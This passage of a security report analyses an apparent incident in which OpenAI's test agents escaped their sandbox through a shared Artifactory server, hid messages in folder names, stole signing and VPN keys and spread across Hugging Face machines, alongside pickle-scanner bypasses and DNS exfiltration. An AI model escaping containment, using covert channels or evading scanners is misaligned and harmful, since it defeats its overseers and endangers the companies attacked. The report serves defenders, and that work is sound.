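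The tool probably caused some of the gaps, since none of the 97,940 forms included an intended use, although many model cards describe one. The dataset figure is more informative, and it is even lower across the whole hub. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models, including rarely downloaded ones, and found that 7.1% had declared training datasets and 29.6% had a named base model. The base model figure is hard to judge because many of the other models may not have one.

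In May 2026 Hugging Face added a filter that hides fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, according to its *Changelog*. The filter is useful, but it presumably depends on what publishers declare. Bills of materials also depend on this. An attacker can fill in every field, so a complete bill of materials is no evidence that a model is safe. Bills of materials are more useful after an incident, for finding the affected models.

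### Safetensors

A Safetensors file starts with a header that gives each block of numbers a name, a shape and a position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. Unlike pickle, the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't put one in the file. The header can be at most 100 MB, which limits how much text a hostile file can make the loader read.

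Safetensors is the default format on the Hugging Face hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face handed the project to the foundation in April 2026 and is working with the PyTorch team to make the format usable in PyTorch itself. This could eventually reduce the risk from pickle files more than any scanner, since many of them exist only because PyTorch saves weights that way by default.

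The format removes code from the weights, but the repository can still contain code elsewhere, such as in custom Python files and chat templates. The Transformers configuration flaw, CVE-2026-4372, could be exploited regardless of the format of the weights. The loader can also have ordinary memory bugs. No format can prevent bad behavior that comes from the weight values themselves, such as writing insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

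### How pickle scanners fail

A static scanner lists the functions a pickle file would import, without loading the file, and compares them with a denylist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the model and monitors its behavior.

*PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates two ways around a denylist. An attacker can use a harmful function that isn't on the list, or reach a listed function through a module that the scanner allows. A dynamic scanner called ModelTracer detected the second method, but only after the harmful function had run, so it needs to run on an isolated machine.

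PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, had three flaws that JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes. Each has a severity score of 9.3.

| CVE | What PickleScan did | Why this failed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | Chose how to read a file from the ending of its name | PyTorch goes by the contents |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Stopped with an error if an archive had a wrong checksum | PyTorch loads the archive anyway |
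| CVE-2025-10157 | Looked for the exact names of dangerous modules | Internal parts of those modules have other names |

In the first two, as in Artifactory's path flaws, two programs interpreted the same input differently. JFrog writes that the third let attackers bypass the check completely, but PickleScan still labelled the file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September, three months before JFrog published them. A company can protect itself against some unknown flaws of this type by rejecting any file that the scanner fails to read, as JFrog recommends.

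Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested scanners on a much larger scale. They put harmful code into 3,000 models. A third of these used a little-known library from PyPI, a third used a module shipped with the model, and a third used a standard Python module that the attacker had replaced. They also ran the scanners on 3,000 popular models that were probably harmless.

| Tool | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
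|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |

Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones. If one upload in 10,000 were malicious, Fickling would raise about 9,400 false alarms for each malicious upload, and weights-only loading would refuse about 180 harmless models. ModelTracer had no false alarms, but 3,000 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean ten false alarms for each malicious upload. These rates also depend on the sample. Weights-only loading refused 1.8% of models here, but about 15% (219 of 1,496) in the PickleBall study, which Pradhan and colleagues cite.

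They also uploaded examples of the three attacks to Hugging Face. The hub's version of PickleScan flagged two of them. The scanners from JFrog and Protect AI and two antivirus services flagged none. JFrog argues that a well-maintained denylist is the best compromise, because strict allowlists tempt developers to turn off the protection. That is a real danger, but the result from JFrog's own scanner weakens its case for denylists.

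The attacks were less practical than these results suggest. Each one requires the victim to install or download something besides the model, and the first two also require the victim to turn off weights-only loading. In the third, the victim installs the attacker's package, and an attacker who can arrange that may not need a model at all. Pradhan and colleagues found that only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories included a list of packages to install. Still, the fake privacy filter also relied on users following a stranger's instructions. Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof", and a clean result should count as weak evidence that a file is safe.

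### One false image and three clients

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a company's proxy repository, as OpenAI's agent did, so that the name of a trusted container image now points to a false one. Three build machines request the image.

The first machine checks only the name. It receives the attacker's manifest and downloads the layers listed there. It computes each layer's digest but compares it with the one in the attacker's manifest, so every layer matches and the machine runs the false image.

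The second machine has the digest of the genuine manifest in its own configuration. It hashes the manifest it received, gets a different value and stops before running anything. This check works even if nobody knows about the flaw in the server. The failed build may be the company's first sign of an intrusion.

The third machine requires a signature from the publisher. It hashes the manifest, looks for a signature on that digest from the expected identity and finds none, so it also stops. The attacker could add a valid signature, but it would have the wrong identity. Hugging Face signs the container images for its Dell Enterprise Hub with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for containers, and its example command checks the signer against a text pattern. If a company's pattern is too loose, it could let other signers through.

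The attacker can still get the third machine to accept an older image that the publisher signed but that has a known flaw. TUF's version numbers and expiry dates would prevent this.

| What the client checks | False image | Older genuine image | New genuine release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Runs it | Runs it | Runs it |
| Recorded digest | Refuses it | Refuses it | Keeps the old version until someone updates the digest |
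| Publisher's signature | Refuses it | Runs it | Runs it |

A company can combine the two checks by having an administrator verify the publisher's signature once for each release and then pin the digest. Its machines will refuse both forged and outdated images.

### Which defences stop a zero-day

Checks on the user's side limit what an attacker can pass on to people who download from the server, but they don't prevent the attacker from exploiting an unknown flaw in it. Preventing the exploit requires a general rule on the server that holds even when one package handler has an undiscovered mistake. The last two rows of the table give examples from the Artifactory and Hugging Face flaws. Isolation only limits the damage after a successful exploit.

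| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Effect on a zero-day in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned digest | Replaced files | A file that was already malicious when the user recorded it | Stops effects downstream |
| Publisher's signature | Replaced files and files from the wrong publisher | Old signed versions, stolen accounts and malicious publishers | Stops effects downstream |
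| Build provenance | Files from an unexpected source or build system | Malicious source code or training data | Stops effects downstream |
| The Update Framework | Replaced, outdated and mismatched files | Malicious files published normally, or theft of enough keys | Stops effects downstream |
| Bill of materials | Nothing directly, but helps to find affected models | False or missing entries | None |
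| Safetensors | Code in the weights file | Code elsewhere in the repository, and altered weights | Stops some effects downstream |
| Pickle scanner on the user's side | Known kinds of malicious pickle file | New methods, and files the scanner misreads | Stops some effects downstream |
| One destination check for all the server's outbound requests | Requests to unapproved addresses | Misuse of approved addresses | Stops some zero-days |
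| Data-only parsing on the server | Code in object formats and templates | Ordinary memory bugs | Stops some zero-days |

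## Limiting the damage when a repository or hub is compromised

Anyone who runs an artifact repository should assume that it has a flaw nobody has reported. They can't patch such a flaw, but they can limit in advance what an intruder would gain by exploiting it.

A measure that only slows an attacker down can still be worthwhile. JFrog says the events behind the Hugging Face intrusion took 3 million GPU hours, though it doesn't explain what it counted. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that much computing would cost $6 million, and few attackers could afford to spend much more.

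### Requiring a login

If anonymous access is off, an outsider needs a credential to download anything. Turning it off at OpenAI would probably have kept agents from reading the signing key they used on 19 July, which had been left in Artifactory's cache. OpenAI says new workloads had not received the shared login for two weeks, so these agents may have had no way to read the files except through anonymous access.

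A login requirement might also have hindered the agents on 8 July, when they began passing messages through the rebuilt server by creating folders whose names contained the messages. OpenAI does not explain how workloads without the shared login could create folders, but anonymous access is one possibility.

Turning off anonymous access does not always keep unauthenticated users out. The Artifactory flaw CVE-2026-42018 let them get an anonymous token even when the setting was off. Turning off anonymous access also requires every laptop and build machine to have a credential, which must be renewed and could leak.

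### Separate credentials that expire quickly

OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory login, so agents in unrelated test runs could read one another's notes. With a separate login for each run, OpenAI could have kept the runs' files apart, and responders to the 27 June alert could have disabled one run's login without affecting the others. Separate logins would not have prevented the token-refresh exploit the day before, which required only an ordinary login.

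Credentials should also expire soon after they are no longer needed. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents took a key for Hugging Face's VPN at 20:18 UTC on 11 July. They connected a Hugging Face machine to the VPN at 21:23, according to noze, and connected the machine they controlled at Modal at 22:59 the next day. A key that lasted one hour would have expired before either connection.

Tailscale, which makes the VPN, writes that workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With this method, a machine proves its identity when it connects, so it doesn't need to store a long-lived key. The stolen key also had the permissions of Hugging Face's automated build system, and the agents could reach 181 devices with it. Narrower permissions would have helped even if the key had lasted for months.

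Short-lived credentials help less while an attacker controls the machine, because the attacker can keep requesting new ones. They don't help at all if the attacker has the signing key. At Hugging Face, the agents found a signing key among a cluster's secrets and made their own valid tokens. A separate signing service that never releases its key would prevent this theft, although an intruder could still request signatures until someone shut them out.

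The main drawback of short-lived credentials is that builds stop if the service that issues them fails. Jobs that run for days also need a way to renew their access.

### Download-only accounts

Most machines only need to download from a repository. OpenAI's timeline calls the shared login a "reader" credential, but from 12 May, agents used it to write messages on the server without exploiting a flaw. A login that could only download would have prevented those messages. OpenAI had given its workloads the login on purpose, although JFrog blames "an upload credential left behind", which sounds like an oversight.

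A download-only account can still make a proxy repository cache new packages. An administrator can prevent this by letting only one trusted account fill the cache. Developers must then wait for that account to fetch each new dependency, which is a nuisance for teams that try out many libraries.

Hugging Face also had accounts with more rights than they needed. One application could write to the company's source code, which let the agents open a pull request and start the build system. More seriously, a configuration error gave full administrator rights to an account shared by several clusters. Correct permissions would have confined the agents to far fewer machines. noze considers that this error helped the agents more than all the zero-days in the attack, but this overstates its role, since the agents needed the flaws in the dataset viewer to reach the account.

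### Limits on where the server can connect

A firewall outside the repository server can allow the server to connect only to the registries it copies from. If an attacker finds a server-side request forgery flaw, the firewall blocks requests to other addresses. At OpenAI, this would have stopped agents from reaching Chromium's bug tracker on 8 July. It would also have blocked the route they used heavily from 9 July, through a public site for testing web requests and another that takes screenshots of web pages.

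OpenAI's outbound controls blocked direct connections from its sandboxes but not connections through Artifactory. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "just bad design" to isolate agents but let all of them reach one shared component with network access. The criticism is fair, because a package mirror needs some outside connections but doesn't need to reach a screenshot service.

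Attackers can also misuse approved addresses. On Hugging Face's workers, the agents' control program fetched its commands from a public Hugging Face dataset. A firewall could hardly have blocked this, because the workers needed to read datasets from the hub. The malicious RubyGems package came from an artifact-storage platform that a company might well approve.

Blocking web traffic may leave other routes open. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cites a demonstration in which the security company Check Point sent data into and out of ChatGPT's code sandbox. The sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but allowed DNS queries, which look up internet names, and Check Point used these to carry the data. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no evidence of abuse. An isolated server should therefore be able to look up only approved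 names.

Someone has to maintain the list of approved addresses, and downloads fail if a registry moves its files to a host that is not on the list. A stricter option is to copy approved packages to the server in advance and give the server no internet connection. That would suit a hacking test with a fixed set of packages much better than a team that writes new software every day.

### Disposable workers without cloud credentials

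A hub can start a fresh worker for each upload and destroy it afterwards. The worker only needs to read one file and return one result, so it doesn't need the hub's database passwords or cloud credentials. Had Hugging Face done this, the first malicious HDF5 file would still have revealed the worker's environment variables, but they would have contained no production credentials.

The agents could still have read the worker's source code and exploited the template flaw, but their control program would have stopped when the worker did, and they would have had to upload another file to continue. In the actual attack, according to noze, they spread across 11 machines with a program that restarted itself. The hub also has to block workers from reaching the cloud metadata service.

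Previews would take longer to appear, and the hub would have to pay for starting so many workers. It could save some money by using one worker for several files from the same account, since an attacker could then reach little besides their own uploads.

### Separate virtual machines

Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the physical one.

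If OpenAI's Artifactory had been running in its own virtual machine, the Linux exploit that agents used on 19 July would have given them control of only that virtual machine.

This measure would have done much less to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, not by breaking out of a virtual machine.

At Hugging Face, the clusters let the agents start containers with access to the underlying machine's files, so the agents did not need a kernel flaw. A cluster can refuse such requests through admission controls, which are rules it applies before starting a container. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and usually start more slowly, and these differences become substantial for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents.

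### What OpenAI and Hugging Face say they changed

The changes in the table come from the companies' own accounts, except that noze is the source for the block on the metadata service.

| Company | Weakness | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandboxes could reach the internet through Artifactory | Blocked access to Artifactory on 20 July, then removed it from the research container environment |
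| OpenAI | Other shared services could also offer a way out | Restricts outbound traffic at the sandbox and, independently, at the cluster |
| OpenAI | Code could escape from a container | Requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
| OpenAI | Supporting software had unknown flaws | Began automated security testing with its own models |
| OpenAI | Staff let tests continue after an alert | Expects staff to pause a test if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
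| Hugging Face | Malicious datasets could read files and run code | Closed both paths |
| Hugging Face | Containers could reach the underlying machine and the metadata service | Added stricter admission controls and blocked the metadata service |
| Hugging Face | Serious alerts did not get a fast response | Alerts a responder within minutes on any day of the week |

Wijk and colleagues' outside review is not evidence that OpenAI's changes work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. When OpenAI described the changes in late August, it was still developing some of them, including tools for running regular automated tests and for stopping all tests of a given type at once.

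The second layer of network control adds almost no protection if one flaw can break both layers, for example because they run the same faulty software. If each layer failed against one attack in ten, and the failures were independent, one attack in a hundred would get through both.

The 30-minute rule may matter more than any of the technical changes, because it works even when nobody has predicted the flaw. However, it applies to alerts from a system that monitors models' reasoning. The alert of 27 June came from a network tool, and staff let the test continue after it. OpenAI says it is also writing escalation rules for security alerts, and these would need to cover cases like the one in June.

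Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That may well be true of future models, but ordinary controls could have stopped the agents at several points in the July incident. The incident is therefore better evidence that the existing controls were weak than that good controls would fail.

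### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real attacks from harmless events in its security alerts. According to Hugging Face, this system first revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals.

noze's summary of the company's later account is less flattering. Several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody put them together in time. Both accounts can be true if the AI system made the connection late. The agents first exposed a worker's secrets early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came nearly 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon.

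A faster response could have prevented much of the damage. The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, and noze reports that they gained administrator rights across several clusters at 22:43. If an alert about the first command had reached someone within minutes, that person would have had more than six hours to shut down the workers.

Elastic, which sells detection tools, recommends watching for events that an attacker can't easily avoid, such as a dataset worker starting a command shell or a credential appearing in an unusual place. The HDF5 file did not start a shell, so a shell alert would have missed it. An alert on the stolen credentials might have caught the agents earlier.

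Elastic also lists behaviors that can distinguish an AI agent from a human intruder. The agents at Hugging Face repeated actions that had already succeeded, and sometimes followed a step that required expertise with a malformed command. Elastic advises against blocking activity on these signs alone, since ordinary scripts can behave the same way.

### When hosted models refused to help

After the attack, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had taken. The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their data, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encoding. A company that fails to identify most of its stolen credentials may leave many of them valid.

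Hugging Face's team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and stolen credentials also stayed within the company.

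Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that this decision received even more attention than the attack. Hugging Face complained that its investigators had to follow the providers' rules while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy".

Providers have good reason to use the filters, because an explanation of how an exploit works can help an attacker as well as an investigator, and anyone can claim to be investigating an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) says that strict filters also block more legitimate requests. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures and was sharing its experience with the providers.

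The best trade-off is probably to verify security teams in advance and give them fewer restrictions. Providers have taken some steps toward this, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing before the attack and OpenAI's later plan to give security teams broader access to GPT-6 Astra. But verification does little for a company that applies in the middle of an attack, and the company's data would still go to an outside provider.

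Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines. This is easier for a company that already owns many GPUs. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, so even the compressed version Hugging Face used, at roughly four bits per parameter, needs at least 376 GB of memory for the weights. A smaller company could rent a machine or try a smaller model. In either case, SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing the model on real attack material before an incident.

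### Waiting before installing new versions

A company can also refuse any package or model version less than, say, a week old, which gives other people time to discover a malicious release. Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX agent's repositories the day they appeared, so a one-week delay would have protected a company from them.

Waiting to install new releases works only if someone examines them in the meantime. Security companies do this automatically for many packages, so the delay would still help even if most ordinary users waited. It is less useful against malicious code that stays hidden for months, and useless if an attacker replaces an old version on a compromised server. A recorded digest protects against that replacement.

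Waiting also delays security fixes. For Artifactory's login bypass, a company that patched its servers evenly over seven days would have left each one exposed to attacks for an average of about 0.6 days. If it had waited a week before patching at the same pace, the average would have been 6.5 days.

A company should therefore install security fixes for its repository server without the delay it can usually apply to new versions of ordinary libraries. The server is a valuable target, and JFrog's own releases are much less likely to be malicious than a stranger's package.

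Some library updates also fix urgent flaws, so the rule needs an exception for them. An attacker who has taken over a publisher's account could describe a malicious version as a security fix, so the exception should depend on an advisory from a separate source, such as a national cybersecurity agency. A person should check that the advisory names the new version. This check takes staff time, and the exception doesn't help when a developer releases a fix long before the advisory, as Hugging Face did with the Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372.

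The conflict is much smaller for model weights, because a new version rarely fixes a security flaw and the old one usually keeps working. The code that loads the weights does need security fixes, so a company should update it on a separate schedule.

The delay is simplest to enforce at the proxy repository, where one setting covers every machine. But an intruder who controls that server can turn the setting off or give a new file an old date. For its most important systems, a company can instead have the build tool check the release date against the public registry. The build machines then need a connection to that registry, which a company with an isolated network may not want to allow.
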